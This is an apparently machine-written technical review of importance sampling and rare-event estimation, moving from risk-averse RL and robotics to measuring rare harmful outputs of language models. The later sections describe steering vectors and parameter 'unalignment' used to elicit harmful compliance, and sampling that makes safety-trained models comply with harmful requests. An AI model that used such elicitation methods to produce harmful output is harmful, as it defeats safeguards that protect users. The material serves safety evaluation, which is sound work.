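In many applications, the goal is to improve the worst outcomes rather than the average. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The usual way to train for CVaR is to simulate a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) shows that this can prevent an agent from ever learning a safe strategy.

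In their maze, a short path to the target passes a guard post. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and then deducts an average of 32 points, with an exponential distribution. The average deduction over all episodes is 6.4 points, but over the worst 5% it is about 76. A longer path avoids the guard and gives better returns over the worst 5% of episodes. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of these was among the worst 5%, so the training algorithm never used them. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes. These episodes had identical returns, so the gradient was zero.

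Greenberg and colleagues instead oversample hard *conditions*, here a guard who appears often and charges a lot. They train on all the episodes at first, then gradually narrow to the worst 5%. Neither change was enough alone. When they only oversampled hard conditions, the agent still never learned from its successes, and when they only narrowed the episodes gradually, it learned the short path.

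A version of the cross-entropy method finds the hard conditions. These depend on the policy, so the algorithm draws 20% of each batch from the original conditions and uses those samples to re-estimate the threshold for a bad outcome and detect new dangers. Once the agent avoids the guard post, the guard no longer affects the outcome, and the sampling gradually returns to the original conditions.

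In a driving test, the agent follows an erratic car whose driver brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so hard braking occurs in about 4% of episodes. The sampler made turns and hard braking more common during training. The new method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines, and eliminated the rare accidents that occurred with a policy trained on average cost.

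The user supplies the list of conditions that can vary and the family of distributions for them, so the algorithm can't find a danger outside that list. Greenberg and colleagues also limit the weights to between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler makes a dangerous condition 25 times too frequent, the correct weight is 0.04, but the limit raises it to 0.2, and the condition counts five times as much as it should. Training therefore still overweights dangerous conditions somewhat.

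### Repeated tail risk over several stages

Multistage stochastic programming chooses a sequence of decisions, such as yearly investments, as uncertain events unfold. Stochastic dual dynamic programming, a standard algorithm for such problems, computes a lower bound on the best achievable cost and estimates an upper bound by simulating the current policy. The analyst can stop once the two bounds are close. The standard upper-bound estimator performs poorly when the objective is CVaR, a problem that Kozmík and Morton (2014) address in *Evaluating policies in risk-averse multi-stage stochastic programming*.

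In a simplified case, a simulation estimates CVaR at the 5% level by multiplying the excess cost in the worst 5% of cases by 20 and ignoring the rest. If it applies this rule at each of five stages, a cost at the end counts only when all five stages fall in their worst 5%. This happens once in 3.2 million runs, and the cost is then multiplied by 3.2 million. If the proposal instead draws half of each stage's scenarios from the worst 5%, each bad draw has weight 0.1. The multiplier then falls from 20 to 2 per stage, or 32 in all, and one run in 32 contributes.

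Kozmík and Morton use importance sampling to reduce this variance. Their preprint, *Risk-Averse Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming*, tests the new estimators on multistage asset allocation with log-normal returns and describes the extra computation as modest. Which scenarios are bad depends on the decision already made, since a fall in share prices hurts only a portfolio that holds shares. The analyst therefore needs a way to rank scenarios for the current portfolio. Kozmík's later paper, *On variance reduction of mean-CVaR Monte Carlo estimators* (2015), derives the proposal analytically for normal variables and outlines how to find one by calculation or sampling for other distributions.

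### Robots that train on their own failures

In training, a gradient estimate has the least variance if the simulator selects each scenario in proportion to its true probability times the size of its gradient. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this result from earlier work. The ideal proposal therefore does not simply favour failures, because a policy may learn a lot from a narrow escape but learns nothing from a scenario in which every policy fails, since that scenario has no gradient.

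He and colleagues use predicted failure as a substitute for the gradient. They train a small neural network, the criticality world model, on the outcomes of the current policy's runs, and its output C(s) ranks scenarios by risk. The proposal mixes this ranking with uniform sampling from a list of N candidates:

q(s) = (1 − ε) C(s)/(sum of C over all candidates) + ε/N.

Here ε is the share of uniform sampling. As in earlier mixtures, it caps the weight of any single choice, at 1/ε if all candidates are equally likely in reality. He and colleagues correct for the oversampling by drawing training examples from the collected data in proportion to their weights. This restores the true frequencies only approximately, and it can't recover scenarios that the simulator never selected.

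Their four-legged robot initially failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 simulated runs over varied terrain. The retrained policy acts only when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the original policy acts otherwise. Six rounds of training reduced the failure rate to 2.43 per 10,000. Lowering the threshold then reduced it to 1.47 with no further training, which accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. Training on randomly chosen terrain never reduced the rate below 3.57, but the two training methods also differed in their settings and amount of data.

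An experiment with a simulated robot arm subject to random pushes gives a closer comparison because it involved no switching and used the same training settings in each round. After 12 rounds, the failure rate was 2.34% with guided sampling and 3.36% with random sampling.

Concentrating on hard cases can weaken a policy elsewhere. On the LIBERO robot-arm tasks, the specially trained policy failed 2.13% of the time when used alone, compared with 1.87% for the original. Switching between the two reduced the failure rate to 1.40%. He and colleagues also trained a small classifier on two data sets of equal size. One covered ten kinds of exception but repeated a single ordinary region, and the other did the reverse. Training on the first raised accuracy on the exceptions that only it covered from 45% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%.

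Here the policy's own failures show which way to tilt the sampling, while people provide the list of scenarios. At the walking robot's initial failure rate, it takes about 2,800 random runs to find each failure. If the rate were 10⁻⁹, there would be no failures to train the criticality model on.

### When oversampling without weights is intended

An analyst may want the best policy for a more dangerous world, perhaps because the estimated probabilities are doubtful or the decision-maker is averse to risk. Minimising CVaR at level α is the same as minimising the ordinary average after making the worst fraction α of outcomes 1/α times as likely. At the 1% level, the insurance fund's collapse counts 100 times as much as in the ordinary average, so cover is worth up to $100 and buying it for $50 is the right decision. The factor of 100 reflects a chosen attitude to risk, whereas the earlier factor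 of 531,441 was a by-product of a simulator setting. A simulation that oversamples the collapse by a factor of more than 100 still needs weights to bring its emphasis back down to 100.

Weights are also unnecessary if the aim is a solution that holds in every state. In *Equilibrium World Models*, Schaab and Scheidegger (2026) solve economic models with neural networks. The usual method trains the network to satisfy the model's equilibrium equations in the states its own simulation visits, so the solution can be wrong in states that follow a rare disaster. Schaab and Scheidegger add disaster states and other deliberately displaced states to the training.

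One test used a growth model in which productivity occasionally collapses and investment can't be reversed. Training on disaster states reduced the equation errors there by about a factor of ten. In a larger model with several countries, the usual method never reached a verified solution from its random starting points, while the new method did from nearly all of them.

Schaab and Scheidegger stress that this changes the objective instead of estimating the same one more precisely, so it is not importance sampling. The solver checks the equations in more extreme states, but the equations still use the true probability of next period's shocks, so the people in the model don't overestimate how likely disasters are. If the network could satisfy every equation exactly, the frequency of each state in training would make no difference. In practice some error remains, and the frequencies determine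 which states have more of it.

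## Estimating rare failures of language models and agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The state is the *prefix* (the prompt and everything written so far), and the disturbance is the random draw. A trajectory is one complete response. The catastrophic event is a set of responses, for example those in which an agent that can run commands deletes important data.

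### Why text has no obvious tilt direction

If a proposal changes the model's token probabilities from p to q, the weight of a response is

w = the product over its tokens of p(token | prefix)/q(token | prefix).

The importance weight is the same product of one-step ratios as before, but it is much harder to find which way to tilt. In the reservoir example, a larger shock always brought a flood closer. Tokens have no such order, and the same token can be harmless after one prefix but complete a failure after another.

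The hitting probability h still gives the ideal tilt and satisfies the usual recursion, now summed over all possible next tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this calculation is very large. GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses.

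The simplest tilt adds a constant to a token's *logit*, the number that the model converts into a probability, which is exponential tilting with the same θ in every state. Suppose failure means writing a certain token. One response in 1,000 reaches a prefix after which that token has probability 10⁻⁵, and after any other prefix its probability is negligible. The failure probability p is then 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the token's odds by 100,000 raises its probability to about one half after the right prefix, but only one run in 2,000 fails because that prefix is still rare. An estimate with 10% relative error takes about 200,000 runs. If the proposal also brought half of its runs to the right prefix, about 300 runs would be enough. A good proposal therefore has to change many token probabilities together, including those of tokens that matter only because they lead up to the failure.

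### Rare inputs

The randomness can come from the prompt instead of the response. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set up this version of the problem in 2025. They draw prompts from a known distribution and ask how often the model's most probable next token is a particular target token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes Wu and Hilton's two kinds of method and adds a third.

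The first kind, importance sampling over prompts, searches for prompts that make the target token more likely and reweights them by their true probability. For the rarest targets, it often finds no prompt that produces the target token, so the estimate is zero.

The second kind works with the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally. The last of these lists determines the next token. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each observed activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so a thousand prompts give a million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they generally aren't, and Parulekar and Liu find that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

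Parulekar and Liu apply adaptive splitting to the activations instead. They fit a probability distribution to observed activations, raise a threshold on the target token's score in stages, and use Markov chain steps to vary the samples that pass each threshold. The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, so it is only as accurate as the fit is in the tail, where there are few observations.

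They tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The ranking depended on how they scored the errors. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

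The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used, the Itakura–Saito loss, has this asymmetry. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

log(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1.

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. An analyst who is estimating an unknown probability can't do that. Parulekar and Liu propose the loss

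∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the asymmetry, with values above 1.5 penalising underestimates more. Whoever uses the estimate should choose α, since underestimating a catastrophic risk and raising a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

### Rare outputs and steering vectors

For an agent or a chatbot, the more common question is how often a fixed prompt leads to a failure when the model samples its response at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing one response per prompt can miss many failures. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used another model to judge the responses. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests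 when it always chose its most probable token. When it sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues get their tilt direction from examples of safe and unsafe texts. They compute the model's average activations on each set and take the difference, called a *steering vector*. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes makes unsafe responses more likely, and a multiplier sets the strength. The same vector changes the token probabilities differently in different states because later layers process the shifted activations together with the prefix.

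Two further settings limit the weights. The first mixes the steered and original probabilities at every token. If the original model has share α of the mixture, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α, so the limit for t tokens is (1/α)ᵗ, which is 1,024 for ten tokens and α = 0.5. The mixtures in earlier sections chose a component once per run, which kept the limit at 1/α for the whole run. The second setting switches the proposal back to the original model after a set number of tokens, so later tokens don't change the weight.

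A version of the cross-entropy method uses a tenth of the requests to pick one combination of strength, share and switching point, which then serves as the proposal for all the requests. The method needs some harmful responses to learn from, which steering produces.

With 1,000 steered responses per request, most estimates agreed with the frequencies in 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

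The comparison is weak at that level. An event with probability 10⁻⁴ occurs on average once in 10,000 responses, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also exclude requests whose reference estimate is zero. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 9.5% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference estimate is at least ten times too high.

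Some of their estimates are far smaller. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², and for a harmless-looking rewording of the same request it is 1.5 × 10⁻³. Ordinary sampling supported the high estimates for reworded requests but could not check the low one. A proposal that missed the usual route to failure would also have produced a tiny estimate.

### Changing the model's weights

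Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model with slightly different parameters as the proposal. (The literature calls these parameters weights, but they are unrelated to importance weights.) Changing the parameters alters the next-token probabilities after every prefix, so the proposal can make both the failure and the lead-up to it more likely.

The direction comes from a *surrogate*, a smooth quantity that the analyst chooses because raising it should make the failure more likely. Here the term does not mean a fast copy of the simulator, as it did earlier. If failure means that a certain token appears somewhere in the response, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token over all steps. This gives a gradient even when the token never appears. The method, Iterative Unalignment, repeats four steps:

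1. Sample 128 responses from the current proposal.
2. Compute the average of S − λR, where S is the surrogate and R is the sum over steps of the relative entropy D(q‖p) between the proposal's and the original model's next-token probabilities.
3. Adjust the parameters to increase this average, treating the sampled text as fixed.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, and lower it otherwise.

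After 300 rounds, they freeze the proposal and estimate p from new responses with ordinary importance weights.

The penalty R is there because frequent failures are not enough. If a share r of the proposal's runs fail, then

(relative error of one run)² = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r,

where χ² measures how far the proposal's failures differ from true failures in their relative frequencies. If 30% of runs fail and the frequencies match perfectly, 10% accuracy takes about 230 runs. With χ² = 9, it takes about 3,200. Penalising χ² directly worked less well, because failures that the proposal hardly ever produces dominate χ², and a batch of 128 responses almost never contains them. Relative entropy in the direction D(q‖p) depends mainly on responses that the proposal does produce. By the same token, it can't bring back a kind of failure that the surrogate ignores.

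The surrogate should therefore be too broad rather than too narrow. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a surrogate for the delete command alone would also make harmless attempts without permission more likely, which wastes samples but does not leave out real failures. In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce one token and used it for broader events (that token or others) and narrower ones (that token together with others). The error grew as the event became either broader or narrower.

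### How to know the true probability

GPT-2 Small writes a 50-token response in 0.023 seconds on the graphics processor that Yang and colleagues used. Checking an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% requires 10¹¹ responses, which would take about 73 years at that speed.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by choosing events whose probability they can compute in another way. In an ordinary run, the model reports the probability of the target token at every step, even though it almost always draws something else. For each run, they add up

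p(target token | prefix), over all steps before the target first appears.

The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears, because the token can first appear at only one step. No run contributes zero, so the average over runs settles quickly. About a million runs gave a reference probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ for one token, with a relative error of 1.3%. The same runs give reference probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

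Such a formula exists only because the event is simple. An analyst who wanted to know how often a token appears would use it instead of a proposal. The test is useful because the proposal is built without the formula, so the failures have to be found from yes-or-no outcomes and the surrogate.

For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as crude sampling on GPT-2 Small, including the compute used for training. This held for responses of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. With 50 tokens, about 1,100 weighted responses worked as well as 92 million from crude sampling, but training the proposal took as much compute as generating another 46,000 ordinary responses.

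The main standard requires only that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and the strictest standard in the comparison is a factor of about three. Crude sampling meets the main standard with 3/p runs, which is just enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The results do not establish the same gain when estimates must be within 10% of the truth.

The gains also shrink quickly for more complicated or more common events. When three given tokens had to appear in a set order, the rarest case had probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the gain, including training, was a factor of 35. When they could appear in any order, the rarest case had probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the gain was a factor of 11. For the most common events of the two kinds, with probabilities of 0.3% and 0.7%, the method including training took at least 50 times as much computation as crude sampling.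 On Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, the method still saved many samples for ten-token responses, but fewer than on GPT-2 Small.

Simpler tilts did worse than the full method. Yang and colleagues trained a constant change to the logits and a steering vector with the same objective, and both lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. The cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on the rare 50-token events with either a steering vector or a change to the logits. When it updated the parameters instead, the version with importance weights hardly raised the failure rate, while the version without them collapsed onto the few responses it had already sampled and gave estimates that were far too low.

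### Tilting whole responses with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give each complete response a score φ and multiply its probability by exp(−λφ), which exponentially tilts the distribution over whole trajectories. They sample from the tilted distribution with transition path sampling, the Markov chain method that keeps part of a trajectory and simulates the rest again. The model itself generates the new ending, so its probabilities cancel and acceptance depends only on the change in score. The analyst therefore needs the responses but not their probabilities. The method also needs no example failures or trained proposal.

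The normalising constants of the tilted distributions are unknown, so Dorman and colleagues run chains at a series of tilts, add some ordinary samples, and solve for all the constants together.

Their model, TinyStories-8M, has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. The two scores are a readability index based on word and sentence length, and the log-probability of the response. With about 400 million generated tokens for each score, the method estimated densities orders of magnitude below the smallest that could be estimated from 4.2 million ordinary responses. It also found an unexpected kind of failure, in which the least readable stories were strings of repeated syllables rather than sophisticated prose, and the model assigned these strings fairly high probability.

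These deep tails have no independent reference. Dorman and colleagues compared the full chains with their first halves, and in parts of the tail the estimate changed by nearly its own size. They conclude that such values are probably of the right order of magnitude. They add that when a property is absent from almost all responses, the analyst has to construct a smooth score that correlates with it.

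### Copying promising prefixes

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting. The original model writes all the text, and at regular checkpoints the method sorts the unfinished responses into groups. It then copies or drops responses so that each group has about the same number, and adjusts their weights to preserve each group's total weight. A small group of unusual prefixes therefore gets about as many continuations as a large group of ordinary ones.

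The method needs no tilt direction, but its groups must separate the prefixes more likely to lead to the failure from the rest. A score designed for finished text is not very informative when only the first few words exist. Liu and colleagues therefore group early prefixes by the model's activations, which can contain information about how the response will continue, and switch to the event score later in the response.

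Their most detailed test estimated the probability that TinyStories-33M writes a toxic story in response to one particular prompt, which is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of the method was 2.2 times as efficient as crude sampling. Grouping by the event score throughout was less than half as efficient as crude sampling, and grouping at random was worse still. Even the best version's estimate from 14,336 responses had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability.

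An analyst who samples from the original model can reuse the responses if the definition of failure changes. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. Proposals tuned to the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they seldom produced the milder cases. Most versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates with errors within 2%.

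### Four methods compared

| Study | Where the direction comes from | Models (parameters) | Rarest event with a reference | Reference | Reported gain over crude sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | A score for the whole response | 8 million | None in the deep tail | 4.2 million ordinary responses | Narrower intervals in the tails |
| Angell and colleagues | Contrast between safe and unsafe examples | Five models, mostly 1 to 8 billion | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 ordinary responses per request | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
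| Yang and colleagues | Gradient of a surrogate | 120 million and 2.6 billion | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Next-token probabilities from a million runs | Over 800 times for single tokens below 10⁻⁷ |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations, then the event score | 33 million, and 7 to 8 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About a million ordinary responses | About 2 times |

The gains in the last column are not comparable with one another, because they refer to different events and standards of accuracy, and because crude sampling becomes a weaker baseline as the event gets rarer. The only direct comparisons come from teams that tested a competing method against their own.

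Yang and colleagues ran the Markov chain method on five of their single-token events, with ten-token responses from GPT-2 Small. They gave it 38% more computing time than their own method needs for a small study, including training.

| True probability | Share of Markov chain samples with the token | Markov chain estimate | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
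| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chains found no failures for the three events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chains' small changes, which may never reach an isolated kind of failure. They warn that chains can pass the standard convergence test without finding such a failure.

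Another possible explanation is that the tilt was too weak. The score was the average log-probability of the target token, and the strongest tilt multiplied a response's probability by the exponential of that score. If the token was ten times as likely at every step of one response as in another, the tilt favoured that response by a factor of only ten. Sampling events with probabilities near 10⁻⁷ requires a far larger factor. The test used the same untuned series of tilts for all five events, so it does not show what a stronger tilt or a better score would achieve.

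Liu and colleagues tested the steering method of Angell and colleagues and got much worse results than its inventors did. On the toxic-story prompt, the standard deviation of its estimates was 3 times the true probability, compared with the 2.4 times that crude sampling would have given with the same number of responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per study, its average estimates for three kinds of harmful request were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. The weighted ensemble's errors were 14% to 26%.

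In two of those three cases, however, the supposedly unsafe proposal produced harmful responses less often than the original model, 2.3% of the time against 2.6% in one and 1.9% against 3.8% in the other. Steering is meant to make harmful responses more common, so this version of the method may not have steered effectively. The harmful responses were also too common to need a special method. At a rate of 2.6%, crude sampling with 1,024 responses has a relative error of about 19%, similar to that of the weighted ensemble.

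On the toxic-story prompt, differences in average error between the methods mean little, because the reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million and has a relative error of 28%.

### Extrapolating from observed risks

Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast rare failures without a proposal distribution. They estimate the failure probability for each of many prompts, fit a curve to the highest values, and extend it to the larger number of prompts that a model will receive after release. Dorman and colleagues note that Jones's team applied this method to the production models Claude 3 and 3.5.

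If F(s) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most s, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds s is

1 − F(s)ⁿ.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 1%. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, but 10,000 prompts after release have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The forecast depends on whether the fitted curve still holds beyond the observed prompts and whether users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

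This approach complements importance sampling because it takes a failure probability for each prompt as input. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that estimating these probabilities by sampling required too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful response instead. Angell and colleagues put their own estimates into the formula above. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each, randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 versions to a test set, and accurately predicted the highest risks in the rest. Since nearly every request had versions in both groups, this result provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

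### Agents and long runs

In principle, the weights extend easily to conversations and tool use. Angell and colleagues give the formula for conversations with several turns, in which only the model's own tokens contribute ratios. The user's replies have the same probabilities under the proposal and the original model, so those probabilities cancel, and a tool's output would cancel for the same reason.

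The length of the run is a greater obstacle. Suppose the proposal differs slightly from the original model in ways that don't affect the failure, and each token multiplies the second moment by 1.01. The total factor is 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ over 10,000 tokens, a length that a long agent run can easily reach. A proposal for such runs would have to tilt only at the few decisions that matter, and the analyst would first have to know which those are.

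Splitting and Markov chain methods avoid this product, but they require restarting an agent partway through a run, which means restoring its files, open programs and accounts along with the text. This is feasible in a sealed test environment, but not once the agent has sent a message to a real person.

Access to the model also limits who can make the estimates. Steering the model, changing its parameters and grouping prefixes by activations all require access to its internals. Outsiders who can only request responses could use the Markov chain method if the service lets them continue a partial response, or a weighted ensemble guided by the event score alone.

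None of these studies gives a verified failure probability for a long, tool-using run of a frontier model. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason step by step before answering, citing the computation required. Of the four teams that studied randomly sampled responses, only Yang and colleagues checked estimates below 10⁻⁷ against reliable reference values. Those checks covered only single tokens, in responses of at most 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and ten from Gemma-2. Estimates for realistic failures also depend on the accuracy of the judge that labels responses. If a real failure happens once in a million responses and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 100,000, even a perfect estimate of how often the judge flags a response will be eleven times the true failure rate.

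## Checking and reporting the estimate

Yang and colleagues could compare their language-model estimates with reference probabilities, but an analyst studying a new system usually has none. Some errors show up in existing runs and others only in new runs, but errors in the simulator itself show up in neither.

### Checks on the runs already done

The analyst should first count the failures. If each run from the proposal fails with probability q, a study of n runs contains no failures with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Too few failures mean the tilt is too weak or points the wrong way.

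The next quantity to check is the largest weight among the failed runs, as a share of their total weight. If one run supplies half the total, the estimate depends mostly on chance. This often happens when the tilt is so strong that the most typical failures become rare in the simulation.

Several runs can also dominate together. If 20 runs supply nearly all the weight in equal parts, the largest share is only 5%, but the estimate is about as uncertain as one based on 20 failures. The *effective sample size* measures this:

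ESS = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²), with both sums over the failed runs.

The study's estimated squared relative error is 1/ESS − 1/n, so an ESS of 100 means a relative error of about 10%. The sums in the ESS should exclude safe runs, because they contribute nothing to the estimate. In the reservoir example, safe runs have such uneven weights that including them would usually reduce the ESS to a few, even with a good tilt.

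The fourth check is to repeat the whole study, including any training of the proposal, with new random numbers. Large differences between the estimates show that the standard error from a single study is unreliable. The analyst should also compare the failures each repetition finds, because the estimates can agree even when they are all wrong. When the cross-entropy method uses small rounds on the flood-and-drought reservoir, some repetitions tilt towards floods and others towards droughts, and all of them estimate half the true probability.

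The table shows typical results for studies of 1,000 runs of the 16-shock reservoir.

| Shift per shock and event | Failed runs | Largest share of weight | ESS | Repeated studies | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, floods only | 500 | 1% | 180 | Vary by about 7% | About 7% |
| −0.25, floods only | 0 | – | – | All zero | Estimate is zero |
| +2, floods only | 1,000 | Usually over half | Usually below 3 | Often differ tenfold | Over ten times too low |
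| +1, floods and droughts | 500 | 1% | 180 | Vary by about 7% | 46% too low |

The last row is an example from Bai and colleagues, restated for the reservoir. Floods begin at 16 and droughts at −16.16, so droughts are 84% as likely as floods. Under the upward shift, a drought has probability 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per run, so the runs are almost certainly the same as in the first row, and all four checks give the same results.

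Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this for a normal variable where failure can occur on either side. If the proposal covers only the nearer side and the number of runs grows moderately as the event becomes rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of failure on that side alone. The true relative error grows exponentially, but the error calculated from the sample is almost always moderate.

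### Checks that need new runs

The fifth check is to run a second proposal that tilts in a different direction. For the reservoir in the last row, a shift of −1 gives an estimate near 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the upward shift gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. One proposal found only droughts and the other only floods, so the true probability is the sum. An analyst who compared only the numbers might conclude that they confirm each other, because with 1,000 runs each they differ by less than two standard errors.

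To avoid this mistake, the analyst can calculate the weight that each failure from the second proposal would have had under the first. Floods have weights of at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ under the upward shift, but a drought would have a weight of at least 3 × 10¹⁰. This requires no further simulation, and it works for failures from an adversarial search if their disturbances are known. The calculation can't reveal a third failure mode that both proposals miss.

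The last check is a crude Monte Carlo run, as long as the budget allows. If none of n runs fails, the analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. This gives

p ≤ about 3/n.

With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/n. Because these runs use the true probabilities, the bound covers every failure mode, including unknown ones, but it is often far above the estimate. If the estimate is 10⁻⁹ and 100,000 crude runs contain no failures, the true probability could still be 30,000 times higher. A single failure in those runs would be strong evidence against the estimate, since the chance of seeing one would be only one in 10,000 if the estimate were correct.

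Crude runs detect large errors more easily than moderate ones. The analyst would need around 400,000 of them for about a four-in-five chance of noticing the 46% error in the table. A less extreme threshold can reveal the missing mode with far fewer runs. If floods begin at 8 and droughts at −8.08, 1,000 crude runs contain about 23 floods and 22 droughts. This shortcut relies on mild and extreme failures happening in the same ways, which they did not in the heavy-tailed reservoir or some of the queues.

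### How many runs are enough

A failed run with weight w adds w/n to the estimate. Let ρ = w/p, so that the run adds a fraction ρ/n of the true probability. In 2018, Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed that, in fairly general conditions, the number of runs needed is about

exp(D(Q₀‖Q)), where D(Q₀‖Q) is the average of log ρ over true failures.

D is the relative entropy that the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. An estimate starts to be reliable at on the order of exp(D) runs. For the flood-only reservoir, exp(D) is about 4 for a shift of 1, 5,200 for a shift of 2 and 32,000 for crude Monte Carlo, where it equals 1/p. High accuracy can take far more runs. With a shift of 2, a relative error of 10% takes 1.1 million.

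The full theorem also depends on how much log ρ varies. With n = exp(D + t) runs, the average size of the relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ > D + t/2),

where the probability is over true failures. If the analyst misses the droughts, log ρ is about 1 for a typical flood and 35 for a typical drought. The average is about 16, so exp(D) is about 13 million. Yet 13 million runs would almost certainly contain no droughts, and the estimate would still be 46% too low. The second term of the bound stays large because nearly half of true failures have a log ρ far above the average.

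Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems in which the event may become rarer or the number of inputs may grow. The ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if

ρ/n converges to zero in probability, for failures drawn from the true process.

In other words, almost every failure that the true process produces must contribute only a negligible part of the estimate if it appears in the sample. Meeting this condition for the reservoir with the missed droughts takes well over 10¹⁵ runs. An analyst can't check the condition using only failures sampled from the proposal, because it concerns failures under the true process. But if any known failure has a weight that is large compared with np, the study has too few runs to cover that kind of failure.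 This matters unless that kind makes up a negligible part of p.

Beh and colleagues call an estimator more consistent than crude Monte Carlo if it converges whenever crude Monte Carlo does. They prove that an importance sampling estimator cannot be more consistent if q, the probability of the event under the proposal, becomes negligible compared with its true probability p. This is because, in n = 1/√(pq) runs, crude Monte Carlo produces √(p/q) events on average, which grows without limit, while the proposal produces √(q/p), which falls to zero. With the reservoir's mistaken shift of −0.25, this n is about 330,000. Crude Monte Carlo then produces about ten floods, while the proposal has a 91% chance of producing none.

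A high failure count is necessary for a reliable estimate but doesn't guarantee one. Beh and colleagues show that the estimate can fail to converge to p even as the number of failures grows without limit.

They also calculate the cost of an error in the tilt direction for normal inputs when the failures lie beyond a flat boundary. If the direction is wrong by an angle φ and the size of the shift is the best for that direction, D rises by

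½m² sin²φ,

where m is the average distance of true failures from the origin, measured at right angles to the boundary. Tilting only 12 of the reservoir's 16 shocks is an error of 30 degrees, which multiplies exp(D) by about 9. With 64 shocks and a threshold of 64, leaving a quarter of them untilted is also an error of 30 degrees, but it multiplies exp(D) by about 3,800. The direction therefore has to be more accurate for rarer events.

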